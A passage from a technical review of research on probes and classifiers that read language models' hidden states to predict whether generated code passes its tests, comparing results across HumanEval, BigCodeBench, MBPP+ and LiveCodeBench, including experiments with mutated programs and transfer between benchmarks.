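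The effect of one factor can also depend on another, which the analysis counts separately as an interaction. Suppose that averaging over tokens gives 70% on benchmark A and 50% on benchmark B, while using the last token gives 50% on A and 70% on B. Both read-out positions average 60%, and so do both benchmarks, so neither factor has any effect by itself and the interaction accounts for all of the variance. Changing the read-out position still changes the result on each benchmark by 20 points, which the averages don't show.

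Something similar happens in the real data. Ribeiro and colleagues analyse both benchmarks together, using only directions tested on the same benchmark they were fitted on. The read-out position alone accounts for less than 1% of the variance, but its interaction with the benchmark accounts for 12%. The benchmark alone also accounts for less than 1%, but all the terms that involve it add up to about 47%. The largest single term, at 15%, is the interaction between the framing used for fitting and the framing used for testing.

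A direction can do much worse when the test prompt uses a different framing from the one it was fitted with. On BigCodeBench, a mean difference fitted with the concept framing and read at the last token scores 63% to 69% when the test prompt also uses the concept framing, but 37% to 55% when the test prompt uses the neutral framing. The extra sentences evidently do more than shift all hidden states by the same amount.

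The main sources of variance differ between the two benchmarks. On HumanEval, the choice of model accounts for 51% of the variance, with average accuracies from 42% for Mistral to 62% for Qwen. The test framing accounts for another 20%, with the neutral prompt doing better. On BigCodeBench, the model accounts for only 11% and the test framing for less than 1%, but the interaction between the two framings accounts for 26%.

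In a last step, Ribeiro and colleagues bring the transferred directions back in and sort all the factors into three groups:

| Source of variance | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting data | 75% | 18% |
| Construction (method, read-out position and framings) | 16% | 42% |
| Model | 9% | 40% |

Having suitable fitting pairs clearly matters most for BigCodeBench. For HumanEval, the choice of model and the way the direction is built matter more than the source of the pairs. This agrees with the first study's best-layer results, where directions from all three sources did about equally well on HumanEval.

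The percentages depend on which models and sources of fitting data the researchers compared, so they shouldn't be taken as fixed properties of the benchmarks. Adding a much weaker model would lower the share of variance due to the fitting data without changing any existing result. On BigCodeBench, leaving out the synthetic set would roughly halve the variance between the sources' average accuracies. On HumanEval, it would hardly change that variance, because MBPP+ and the synthetic set have almost the same average there.

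### Mean difference, LAT and the read-out position

The mean difference is the only choice Ribeiro and colleagues can recommend for both benchmarks. When directions are fitted on the test benchmark itself, it averages 56.7% on BigCodeBench and 52.8% on HumanEval. The overall averages are 52% and 50%, which implies about 47% for LAT on each. For instance, when the framing is neutral throughout and the response tokens are averaged, Qwen reaches 77.4% on BigCodeBench with the mean difference and 65.7% with LAT.

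Most of this advantage disappears in transfer. When fitted on MBPP+ and tested on BigCodeBench, the mean difference averages 35.2%. The overall average is 35%, so LAT must be within about a point and a half of it. Both methods are also close to 22% when fitted on synthetic pairs. On HumanEval, the mean difference still leads by about 3 points when fitted on MBPP+ and about 1 point when fitted on the synthetic set. It remains a sensible default, but it doesn't make up for unsuitable fitting pairs.

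The better read-out position depends on the benchmark. The following ranges are for a mean difference fitted on the test benchmark with the neutral framing throughout:

| Test benchmark | Last token | Average over response tokens |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 48–54% | 71–77% |
| HumanEval | 65–75% | 50–64% |

Ribeiro and colleagues measure this reversal but don't explain it. BigCodeBench solutions are more than twice as long, so an average might preserve information about early lines that the last token's state has lost. An average over the whole program would also capture its general style well, and style may identify the reference solutions on BigCodeBench. Which explanation is right matters a lot for transfer, because a style clue would be useless for ranking several programs by the same author.

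The configuration that works best within BigCodeBench, which averages over response tokens and uses the neutral framing, transfers poorly. When the mean difference comes from MBPP+ instead, accuracy on BigCodeBench falls from 73.5% to 36.3% for Mistral and from 74.8% to 41.1% for OpenCoder. Mistral's best transferred result on BigCodeBench is 60.0%, with the concept framing in both fitting and testing. That configuration gives 64.6% when fitted on BigCodeBench, so it loses only 4.6 points.

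### Could anyone have chosen the best configuration?

On HumanEval, some directions fitted on other tasks do better than directions fitted on HumanEval. Qwen reaches 79.1% with pairs from MBPP+ and 74.5% with pairs from HumanEval. OpenCoder reaches 71.0% with MBPP+ pairs, 70.5% with pairs from the synthetic tasks and 65.4% with HumanEval pairs. Mistral does worse with MBPP+ pairs (55.1%) than with HumanEval pairs (64.6%). All these results use the mean difference, the last token and the neutral framing.

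Qwen's lead of 4.6 points is not much evidence that MBPP+ is the better source. The accuracy of the HumanEval directions has a standard deviation of 9.2 points over the ten splits, and fitting them with the concept framing instead raises their average to 79.4%. A direction from another benchmark can match the best one from HumanEval, which matters more than the size of the lead. This match is unlikely to be a lucky result among many, because LAT gives 78.1% in the same setting and fitting with the function framing gives 79.1%.

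Fitting the direction and choosing its layer used no HumanEval labels. Those labels are needed only to choose this configuration from the 24. That choice matters because Qwen's accuracy on HumanEval drops from 79.1% to 34.0% if the test prompt for the same mean-difference setup uses the concept framing.

Without such labels, a user who copied the best settings from another benchmark would have got poor results here. The settings that work best within BigCodeBench give Qwen only 50.4% and Mistral 32.3% on HumanEval with MBPP+ pairs. In the other direction, the settings that give Qwen 79.1% on HumanEval give all four models between 19% and 23% on BigCodeBench, slightly worse than guessing.

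A user might also choose the settings that work best on held-out MBPP+ programs, which requires no target labels. This might work for HumanEval, whose tasks are similar. Neither study reports how the configurations rank within MBPP+, so readers can't tell from the published results whether this rule would have found the right one. It could not have found the right one for both benchmarks, because it would choose the same settings for each, and the settings that work are different.

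Ribeiro and colleagues advise using a validation split to choose the read-out position and framing for each model and benchmark. This requires labelled programs from the target, which could also be used to fit a new direction. Fitting is probably the better use on BigCodeBench, where directions fitted on 46 of its own tasks do much better than transferred ones. On HumanEval, a few labels might be enough to choose among existing directions. With 15 labelled tasks, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 11 points, which is small enough to distinguish a direction with 79% accuracy from one with 34%, but not from one with 71%. No one has yet tested how many labels this choice needs in practice.

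### Two sets of figures for one configuration

The second study's sweep includes the first study's configuration, but the results are often lower. For LAT directions fitted and tested on BigCodeBench, accuracy across the four models was 50% to 56% in the first study and 40% to 43% in the second. OpenCoder's accuracy fell the most, from 56.3% to 39.6%.

Ribeiro and colleagues report one difference in set-up between the two studies. The code published with the first study joined the parts of each prompt into one plain string, while the follow-up assembles them in a structured way, for example with the model's chat template for the neutral framing. A chat template adds the markers used in the model's training to set off user messages and model replies. These markers change the context in which the model processes the program, and they can also change which token comes last. Since LAT here uses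 only the last token's state, this formatting difference could plausibly have a large effect.

The studies may also differ in their random splits and in which failed attempt represents each task in the fitting set, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap as large as OpenCoder's. In both studies, OpenCoder's accuracy has a standard deviation of 5.1 points over ten splits, so the average should be uncertain by only about 2 points. Ribeiro and colleagues also report reproducing the published accuracies as a check on their method, which makes a simple error in either study less likely. They did not separately compare the two ways of assembling prompts, so that difference is only the probable cause of the gap.

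The change also affects conclusions about transfer. When directions fitted on MBPP+ are tested on BigCodeBench, Mistral's score falls from 47.8% to 32.2% and Qwen's from 40.2% to 20.5%, while CodeLlama's rises from 25.8% to 30.1%. This changes the ranking of the models and moves Qwen from well above chance to slightly below it. The standard deviations for these transferred results are also larger, between 3.6 and 7.6 points instead of less than 1, and probably give a more realistic idea of how much the results depend on which 24 programs a user has.

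## Program pairs that differ only in the bug

The two programs in an ordinary contrast pair differ in more than the bug. For the HumanEval task that asks for the sum of the odd numbers at even positions, the reference solution is a single list comprehension, and the failed attempt is a loop that keeps a running total. The attempt also has a longer variable name and tests for odd numbers with "not equal to 0" instead of "equal to 1". The only difference that affects the result is that the loop visits the odd positions instead of the even ones. If any of the other differences recur across tasks, a direction fitted on such pairs can capture them along with the bug.

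Ribeiro and colleagues therefore built pairs in which the incorrect program is a copy of the correct one with a single fault. They expected a sharper direction because nothing else would differ between the two programs. But the new directions ranked candidate programs slightly worse on HumanEval and far worse on BigCodeBench.

### Who wrote the program

The two programs in every ordinary pair differ in authorship as well as correctness, because the researchers paired a reference solution with a model's failed attempt. They assembled the test candidates in the same way, so a direction that perfectly separated reference solutions from model-written programs would reach 100% selection accuracy without containing any information about correctness.

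Neither study tests whether this happens, so the authorship explanation is only an inference from how the researchers collected the programs. Ribeiro and Devanbu come closest to this explanation, suggesting that where the candidate programs came from may partly explain why transferred directions behave differently when a model ranks its own programs.

The very low accuracy of token likelihood on BigCodeBench (5% to 6%) suggests the same thing. A model computes its token probabilities from its hidden states, so these states must contain something that separates most reference solutions from the failed attempts. That could be what the programs do rather than who wrote them. If a task's wording invites a particular mistake, all three models that supplied the failed attempts may have made it, and the models in the experiment may also assign it a high probability. They would then give the reference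 solution a low probability because it avoids the mistake.

### Building the pairs

The method comes from mutation testing, in which programmers plant small faults in working code. Ribeiro and colleagues parse a reference solution into a syntax tree, and a generator then applies one of 20 operators. Some operators change arithmetic or comparisons, for example turning a + b into a − b. Others replace a constant or a variable, and a third group deletes statements, drops conditions or changes return values. The generator checks types to avoid changes that would only make the program crash, such as subtracting one string from another.

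In the correct solution of the odd-numbers task, a condition decides whether a number x at position idx goes into the sum. The operator that replaces comparisons can turn this condition (first line) into a faulty one (second line):

```
idx % 2 == 0 and x % 2 == 1
idx % 2 != 0 and x % 2 == 1
```

The resulting mutant adds up the odd numbers at odd positions. This is the same mistake as in the model-written loop, but the mutant differs from the correct program in only one character.

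Some mutations don't change a program's behavior, or change it in ways the tests don't detect. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore ran every mutant and kept only those that failed the benchmark's tests. This left 27,928 mutants for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval.

A direction might still separate these pairs by a superficial trace of the edit, such as the missing line after a deletion. To counter this, Ribeiro and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct rewrite the mutants with different names and structure but the same behavior. Since a rewrite can repair the fault or add another, they reran the tests and kept only the rewrites that failed in the same way as their mutants. This left 9,585 rewrites for 593 BigCodeBench tasks and 1,262 for 66 HumanEval tasks.

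They fitted one set of directions on reference solutions and mutants, and another with the rewrites added. By default, each task contributed one mutant and, where available, one rewrite. The mutant was more likely to come from a common mutation operator than a rare one.

### Accurate on mutants, inaccurate on real candidates

The table gives accuracy in percent for the mean difference, averaged over the four models and all read-out positions and framings. "Held-out pairs" are pairs of the same kind from other tasks. "Benchmark candidates" are the usual four candidates per task.

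| Benchmark | Fitting pairs | Held-out pairs | Benchmark candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | Ordinary | – | 56.7 |
| BigCodeBench | Mutants | 83.3 | 19.6 |
| BigCodeBench | Mutants and rewrites | 81.7 | 19.0 |
| HumanEval | Ordinary | – | 52.8 |
| HumanEval | Mutants | 71.6 | 47.6 |
| HumanEval | Mutants and rewrites | 71.1 | 48.5 |

The two columns of results have different chance levels. The held-out test for mutants has one mutant per task, so guessing would apparently give 50%, compared with 25% on the benchmark candidates. If each task had three mutants and the reference solution beat each one 83.3% of the time, it would come first in 50% to 83% of tasks. The BigCodeBench figures therefore don't show that mutants are easier to detect than ordinary failed attempts, only that the mutants share some property that a linear direction can detect in new tasks.

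That property does not help rank BigCodeBench's own candidates. Pairs from MBPP+, a different benchmark, give 35.2% there, well above the 19.6% from mutants of BigCodeBench's own solutions. Mutants of HumanEval solutions give 22.2%, so matching BigCodeBench's task type and libraries made no difference.

Transfer the other way, from BigCodeBench mutants to HumanEval, gives 29.8%. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the harder benchmark may produce a direction that transfers better. But MBPP+ pairs also do better on HumanEval (44.4%) than on BigCodeBench, so a simpler explanation is that HumanEval's candidates are easier to rank with a direction learned on any other benchmark.

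Ribeiro and colleagues also fitted on every available mutant instead of one per task. This raised accuracy on held-out pairs to 85.9% for BigCodeBench and 78.4% for HumanEval, but accuracy on the benchmark candidates stayed at 19.1% and 48.0%. LAT produced the same pattern as the mean difference.

### How much is due to the layer

On BigCodeBench, directions fitted on mutants are 37.1 points less accurate than directions fitted on ordinary pairs. Part of this gap arises because the layer that best separates reference solutions from mutants is not the best one for ranking independent candidates. When Ribeiro and colleagues chose the layer on held-out BigCodeBench candidates, as they do for ordinary pairs, the accuracy of the mutant-fitted directions rose from 19.6% to 32.9%. The choice of layer thus explains 13.3 points of the gap, and the remaining 23.8 points come from the direction itself.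 At the layer that does best on the test tasks, the gap is similar at 24.8 points, with 36.8% accuracy for mutants and 61.6% for ordinary pairs.

On HumanEval, choosing a better layer adds only one point, from 47.6% to 48.6%. The direction accounts for the remaining 4.2 of the original 5.2 points.

A good explanation has to account for both this contrast between the benchmarks and the below-chance scores on BigCodeBench. With directions fitted on mutants, all four models score below the 25% expected from guessing, from 17.5% for Mistral to 22.7% for OpenCoder. Ribeiro and colleagues treat these scores as close to guessing, which is fair for any one model, but guessing would not usually produce an average as low as 19.6% across all four.

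### Damaged copies and independent programs

Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the BigCodeBench result to a mismatch between the training pairs and the test programs. They argue that telling a program from a buggy copy of itself is a different task from judging an independent attempt, which may use a different algorithm and structure.

Suppose a bug lowers the probe's score for a program by 1 point. A mutant that differs from the correct program only in that bug will always score lower. Two independently written programs might differ by 5 points because of their algorithms or style, and the bug would then have little influence on which one scores higher.

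Adding rewrites would not solve this problem for the mean difference. If the rewrites move the hidden states in many different directions, they largely cancel in the average, so the fitted direction hardly changes. The method cannot learn to ignore a property just because it varies. The unchanged accuracy after adding rewrites is therefore weak evidence that surface differences don't matter.

The mismatch could be smaller on HumanEval, where short solutions leave less room for independent programs to differ. But irrelevant variation should only push accuracy towards 25%, so it does not explain why the average on BigCodeBench is below that.

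### Unrealistic faults

The planted bugs may also be too unlike the mistakes models make. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, since their generator checks types but not whether the bugs are plausible.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors Made by Large Language Models*, examined 557 wrong HumanEval solutions from six models, including GPT-4. Some of the mistakes are just like mutations. In a task where the correct program checks whether a number is even and at least 8, CodeGen-16B wrote "at most 8" and InCoder-1.3B wrote "at least 4". But most errors spanned several lines, and fixing them often meant restructuring the program.

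This evidence comes from HumanEval, where directions fitted on mutants lose only about 5 points. The difference between one-line and multi-line faults could explain the BigCodeBench result only if it matters much more there. It might, because the mutation operators produced different faults on the two benchmarks. The most common mutation on BigCodeBench was a deleted statement (about 31%), while on HumanEval it was a changed constant (about 27%). Deleting a line can leave a variable undefined, a mistake that GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash would seldom make.

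Neural networks that classify existing code as buggy or not can do much worse on real bugs than on planted ones. Researchers often train these detectors on planted bugs because real ones are scarce. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, trained one this way to find places where a programmer had used the wrong variable. It was almost perfect on new planted bugs, but on real bugs from GitHub, its precision (the share of warnings that are right) fell by 7% and its recall (the share of bugs found) by 56%.

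The real bugs in this experiment were also uses of a wrong variable, the same kind of small edit as the planted ones. A large loss in performance can therefore occur even when the faulty programs were not written independently of the correct ones. When He and colleagues added many correct functions to imitate a real code repository, precision fell to 3%. This further drop reflects how rare bugs are in practice, and it does not arise when a probe ranks four candidates for one task.

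A second round of training on a few hundred real bugs, mixed with many correct functions, raised precision considerably. For wrong operators, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, precision rose from 9.7% to 52.3%, while recall fell only from 49.1% to 44.0%. Real bugs were essential to this result, since a second round with planted bugs and the same proportion of correct code gave a precision of 26.9% and a recall of only 5.9%. For wrong variables, the second round on real bugs raised precision from 3.4% to 64.8% but cut recall from 35.4% to 13.7%.

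The mismatch also affects models trained on real bugs. In *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (2023), these models did worse on planted bugs than models trained on planted ones. The real bugs came from other software projects, however, which may account for part of the difference.

The comparison with probes is limited because He and colleagues trained a whole network on about 150,000 planted bugs of each kind, which is ample data for learning their peculiarities. The mean difference only averages a few dozen or a few hundred hidden states. It can still pick up a peculiarity that most mutants share, so the high accuracy on held-out mutants doesn't establish whether the direction detects incorrect behavior or merely odd code.

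### A missing authorship signal

Mutants are made from the reference solution, so they remove any authorship signal that helped the ordinary directions. If that signal was strong on BigCodeBench and weak on HumanEval, as the token likelihoods suggest, losing it would hurt performance far more on BigCodeBench. This explanation fits the contrast between the two benchmarks better than the others do.

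Authorship could also help explain the below-chance accuracy. If a direction fitted on mutants detects odd or improbable code, it would separate mutants from reference solutions well. But it would tend to rank the correct program low on BigCodeBench, where the models assign lower probability to the reference solutions than to most failed attempts. HumanEval's failed attempts come from much smaller models sampled with high randomness, and their code may contain the kind of slip that such a direction detects.

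The rewrites provide some evidence against the authorship explanation. Since Qwen wrote them, a reference solution and a rewritten mutant again come from different authors. Adding them should have restored part of any authorship signal, yet accuracy on BigCodeBench went from 19.6% to 19.0%. Accuracy also barely changed when the layer was chosen on the benchmark itself (32.9% without rewrites and 32.7% with them). The test is weak, because barely half of the mutated tasks have a rewrite and each rewrite starts from the reference solution's code. Qwen's style may also differ from that of the models that wrote the BigCodeBench attempts.

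When one model writes all the candidates, authorship can't help identify the correct ones. In a test of this kind, Ribeiro and Devanbu's BigCodeBench directions ranked a correct program first slightly less often than random selection did for all four models. This supports the explanation, though very few of the candidates were correct.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Fitting directions on two more kinds of program pair would distinguish between the three explanations. Each row of the table differs from the one above it in only one property.

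| Fitting pair | Realistic fault | Independent programs | Different authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution and its mutant | no | no | no |
| Failed attempt and its repaired version | yes | no | no |
| Passing and failing attempts by one model | yes | yes | no |
| Reference solution and another model's failed attempt | yes | yes | yes |

With the layer chosen on BigCodeBench, accuracy on its candidates is 32.9% for the mutants and 56.7% for the ordinary pairs in the last row. Nobody has reported accuracy for the two rows in between. If repaired attempts already gave close to 57%, the main problem with the mutants would be their unrealistic faults. A large gain from switching to independent attempts by one model would support the mismatch that Ribeiro and colleagues propose. If accuracy rose only when the two programs in a pair had different authors, much of the ordinary directions'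 success would be due to authorship. Testing all four directions on candidates from a single model would check this, because any advantage due to authorship should then disappear.

The repaired attempts would take the most work. Wang and colleagues fixed their 557 HumanEval solutions by hand and kept each model's approach, as such pairs require, but the BigCodeBench solutions would need new repairs. A possible substitute is the set of 1,217 labelled pairs that Kassem and colleagues made by having a language model insert one error into solutions from both benchmarks. Ribeiro and colleagues preferred their own mutants because the Kassem set contains some wrong labels and no rewrites. Passing and failing attempts by one model are easier to collect, since repeated sampling produces both for many tasks.

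## Probes trained on thousands of a model's own programs

In a second group of studies, researchers have the language model attempt every task in a benchmark about ten times. They then run the tests once on each attempt and train a classifier to predict the results from the model's hidden states. Ten attempts at each of a thousand tasks give 10,000 labelled programs, compared with the 5 to 46 contrast pairs in the small-scale studies.

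One model writes all the programs, so a classifier can't succeed by telling reference solutions from model-written code, and all the mistakes are the model's own. But the data are no longer balanced within tasks, so a classifier that only recognises hard tasks can predict many results correctly.

Most of these classifiers are small neural networks or sets of decision trees, which can combine the numbers in a hidden state in ways that a linear probe's weighted sum can't. The results are still relevant to linear probes, because the more flexible classifiers performed little or no better when researchers compared the two.

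### From MBPP to HumanEval

*Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool of this kind called Openia. It feeds the last layer's hidden state for the last generated token into a neural network with two hidden layers. The researchers used two DeepSeek Coder models, two Code Llama models and Magicoder, ranging from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. Each model wrote ten solutions for every task in HumanEval, for 500 tasks from MBPP, and for the 1,825 tasks in DevEval, which ask for a function inside an existing software project.

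Generating and preparing a set of 24,890 programs took about 86 hours on one graphics card, while training the classifier took about a minute. For one DeepSeek model, accuracy on unseen tasks rose from 0.71 with a fifth of the training data to 0.77 with three fifths, and hardly changed with more data.

On unseen tasks from the same benchmark, Openia predicted the test result correctly for 73% to 79% of the programs. When Bui and colleagues trained it on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval, its accuracy was 56% to 69%. They attribute the drop partly to the benchmarks' different prompt templates. In a preliminary experiment, training on a mixture of prompts raised accuracy from 68% to 72%.

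Openia always uses the same layer and token, although the best choice varies from model to model. Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, therefore built AutoProbe, which learns how much weight to give each state. It collects states from regularly spaced layers at four positions: the first and last tokens of the response, and the first and last tokens of the code inside it. For each state hᵢ it computes a weight

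αᵢ = exp(w · hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(w · hⱼ)

so that all the weights add up to 1. It multiplies each state by its weight, combines the results into one vector, and passes this vector to a classifier. Training sets w and the classifier together. AutoProbe is not a linear probe even with logistic regression as its last step, because the weights themselves depend on the hidden states.

The extra states can help, as in one MBPP task that asks for a function to check whether a number is the difference of two squares. Code Llama, DeepSeek Coder and Magicoder all wrote nearly the same nested loop, which checks for a sum of two squares instead. Openia flagged only Code Llama's version as wrong, while AutoProbe flagged all three.

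The table gives accuracy in percent on HumanEval after training on MBPP. The first column of results shows the accuracy of always guessing the more common class, calculated from the class counts that Vu and colleagues report. The last column shows the accuracy at the best single layer and token position, which the researchers found using the HumanEval labels.

| Model | Same answer for all | Openia | AutoProbe | Best single state |
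|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 53 | 66 | 63 | 66 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 79 | 65 | 71 | 77 |
| Code Llama 7B | 61 | 69 | 68 | 69 |
| Code Llama 13B | 59 | 64 | 68 | 74 |
| Magicoder 7B | 73 | 56 | 69 | 74 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 56 | 61 | 65 | 70 |

AutoProbe scores about 4 points higher than Openia on average, but slightly lower for two models. For DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and Magicoder, calling every program correct would beat both tools. Even the best single state does worse than this baseline for DeepSeek Coder and only about a point better for Magicoder. For the other four models, both tools beat always giving the same answer by about 5 to 13 points.

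A misplaced threshold could cause the poor results for those two models. Both models passed the tests in about 64% of their MBPP attempts but in 79% and 73% of their HumanEval attempts, so a threshold that suits MBPP may reject too many HumanEval programs. The probes could still rank HumanEval programs well. AUROC would measure this, but neither study reports it. Bui and colleagues did use Openia's scores to choose one program per task, which raised the share of solved HumanEval tasks by 1 or 2 percentage points for each of three models, or only two or three of the 164 tasks.

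The same caution applies to Openia's accuracy on DevEval, which was between 75% and 86%. Depending on the model, 75% to 88% of the programs fail their tests, so answering "incorrect" every time would do about as well.

Both studies also used OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini to judge the programs. It judged 91% to 97% of the HumanEval programs correctly, far more than either tool, and 70% to 87% of the DevEval programs. Having it reason about each program costs much more than using a probe, and it may have seen HumanEval's solutions in training.

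### More elaborate classifiers bring little

Klassert worked with larger and newer models: Qwen3-Coder, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano and the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3.1. Each model wrote ten responses to every problem in LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, or more than 10,000 per benchmark. The software that generated the responses does not give access to hidden states, so Klassert fed the saved texts back through the models with other software to record them. Token probabilities differed slightly between the two pieces of software, so the recorded states are close approximations of the originals.

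The standard classifier in the thesis is XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, with the state of the last code token as input, XGBoost reached an AUROC of 0.903. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 0.897, and one with two hidden layers reached 0.906. Across all four models and both benchmarks, the AUROCs of XGBoost and the network with two hidden layers differed by at most 0.02.

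More input didn't help consistently either. Joining the states of two tokens raised AUROC in some cases and lowered it in others. Klassert also trained an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence step by step, on the states of all tokens from the start of the code onwards. On LiveCodeBench it did worse than the trees for every model, by 0.106 for Nemotron. Another version used mainly the states at line ends, an idea from Yuheng Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Risk Assessment Framework for Code LLMs via Leveraging Internal States*. It scored up to 0.027 higher for three models on BigCodeBench but lower on LiveCodeBench.

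The thesis has no linear probe for comparison, but Vu and colleagues tried logistic regression as AutoProbe's final step on CodeGemma's MBPP programs. It was right 77% of the time, compared with 76% for the neural network. If the hidden states encoded correctness only as a complicated combination of features, the larger classifiers should have shown clearer gains.

A few of the highest figures depend on the share of programs that are correct. Klassert's best F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, is 0.96 for Nemotron on LiveCodeBench. But 87.5% of Nemotron's programs pass, so calling all of them correct would give 0.93. AUROC is the safer measure here because giving every program the same answer doesn't produce a high score. Klassert also left out the roughly half of Nemotron's responses that contained no program, often because the model had used up its 4,000 tokens on reasoning.

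Klassert also checked whether the classifier's probabilities match how often programs pass, using the Brier skill score, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average pass rate. On an existing set of Qwen3-Coder's answers to LiveCodeBench problems, the trees scored 0.59, while the best of several methods that correct the model's output probabilities scored 0.47. Part of this lead may come from the set's answers without any code, which should be easy to recognise. On BigCodeBench, no classifier with a single state as input scored above 0.14, even without transfer.

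### Between contest problems and library tasks

LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench differ from each other far more than MBPP and HumanEval do. The table gives Klassert's AUROC on each benchmark for classifiers trained on that benchmark or on the other one, using the brief wording of BigCodeBench. Each figure for a classifier trained on the other benchmark is the best of six choices of token positions on the target programs, so it is somewhat optimistic.

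| Model | LiveCodeBench, trained on itself | LiveCodeBench, from BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench, trained on itself | BigCodeBench, from LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Olmo 3.1 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

Every transferred classifier does better than chance but worse than a classifier trained on the target benchmark. Klassert concludes that one classifier can serve several kinds of task, but that the best results still require training on the target.

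The prompt explains little of the gap between the benchmarks. Klassert's third prompt for BigCodeBench includes examples in LiveCodeBench's format. When classifiers were trained and tested on BigCodeBench, this prompt raised the best single-token AUROC from 0.65 to 0.72 for GPT-OSS and from 0.64 to 0.68 for Nemotron, but lowered it for the other two models. All four stayed far below their LiveCodeBench figures. The prompt matters more for transfer. Training on BigCodeBench with this prompt raised AUROC on LiveCodeBench by about 0.07 for Nemotron and Olmo, to 0.84 and 0.81, but hardly changed it for Qwen3-Coder and GPT-OSS.

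Changing the library affects AUROC much less than changing the benchmark. BigCodeBench sorts its tasks into seven domains, such as cryptography or networking. For each domain, Klassert trained the classifier without the tasks that use that domain and then tested it on those tasks. Averaged over the seven domains, AUROC changed by between −0.020 and +0.022, depending on the model. This is a mild test, since many BigCodeBench tasks combine several libraries, and a task from the missing domain may call a library that appeared in training.

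To see whether the classifier depends on a fixed token position, Klassert also trained and tested it on the hidden state from a random token. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, AUROC was 0.90 with tokens from the very end of the response, 0.85 with tokens from its last 5%, and 0.82 with tokens from anywhere after the start of the code. On BigCodeBench, it fell from 0.68 to 0.58. A monitor that can't rely on a fixed position would therefore still work for contest problems, but would be only slightly better than chance on library tasks.

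Campos and colleagues also trained on each of the two benchmarks and tested on the other, using a linear probe. They asked Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b a yes-or-no question about whether their own programs were correct. The probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token of this prompt, fitted on 512 passing and 512 failing programs. Output confidence, here the probability of "Yes", comes from the same forward pass. gpt-oss-20b normally reasons before it answers, but they made it answer directly.

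They repeated every experiment on three splits of the problems. For transfer, they chose the layer using only programs from the benchmark on which they fitted the probe, so the target's labels played no part. These are the average AUROC values for program correctness:

| Model | Method | LiveCodeBench, fitted on itself | LiveCodeBench, from BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench, fitted on itself | BigCodeBench, from LiveCodeBench |
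|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Confidence | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.648 | 0.650 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Linear probe | 0.844 | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3-Coder | LAT | 0.844 | 0.731 | 0.590 | 0.580 |
| gpt-oss | Confidence | 0.723 | 0.721 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| gpt-oss | Linear probe | 0.793 | 0.690 | 0.649 | 0.575 |
| gpt-oss | LAT | 0.767 | 0.676 | 0.608 | 0.618 |

The confidence method uses the source benchmark only to set the temperature of the output probabilities. Campos and colleagues also tested two methods that first search for the part of the hidden state that controls the model's answer. When fitted on LiveCodeBench, these two scored between 0.64 and 0.65 on BigCodeBench. All the trained methods transferred this way scored between 0.58 and 0.66, close to the 0.59 to 0.69 they reach when fitted on BigCodeBench itself.

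Campos and colleagues also cite an earlier paper, *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* by Gros and Devanbu (2025), in which probes on hidden states fell behind when the dataset changed.

### A low ceiling on BigCodeBench

The small loss on BigCodeBench is weak evidence of good transfer, because even the best method fitted on BigCodeBench itself reaches only 0.69. Methods that start between 0.59 and 0.69 can lose only about 0.1 to 0.2 before reaching chance (0.5), while a probe for LiveCodeBench starts at 0.84 and can lose 0.34.

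In Klassert's figures, transfer to BigCodeBench is no better than transfer to LiveCodeBench when measured from chance, and for Olmo and Nemotron it is clearly worse. Qwen3-Coder's transferred classifier keeps about 80% of the target classifier's advantage over chance in both directions, even though it loses only 0.036 when it moves to BigCodeBench and 0.079 when it moves to LiveCodeBench. For the other three models, the transferred classifier keeps 50% to 63% of that advantage on BigCodeBench and 65% to 71% on LiveCodeBench.

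The two linear probes transferred from contest problems to BigCodeBench's library tasks predict correctness no better than the models' output confidence. For Qwen3-Coder, the transferred probe scores 0.656 and confidence scores 0.650. Campos and colleagues found that rerunning the same configuration on different machines can change a result by up to 0.02, so the two are effectively equal. For gpt-oss, the transferred probe scores 0.07 below confidence.

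It is less clear why all the scores on BigCodeBench are so low. Qwen3-Coder judges its own library code poorly, accepting 72% of its BigCodeBench programs when only 40% pass. If the model is wrong about a library function when it writes a program, it is probably still wrong when it rereads the program, and its hidden states then contain little that could reveal the mistake. Vague task descriptions could also lower the scores, but the examples Klassert added should have reduced that problem, and they didn't raise AUROC for every model.

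### When asking the model beats the probe

The move from BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench has no such ceiling. Qwen3-Coder's linear probe falls from 0.844 to 0.697 there, while confidence, which needs no labelled programs, scores 0.815. It is surprising that the probe does worse, since it uses hidden states from the same forward pass that produces the answer.

The way a model computes its answer suggests an explanation. After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state h and multiplies it by a separate weight vector for each possible token. Ignoring the rescaling,

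log(p(Yes) / p(No)) = (w_Yes − w_No) · h

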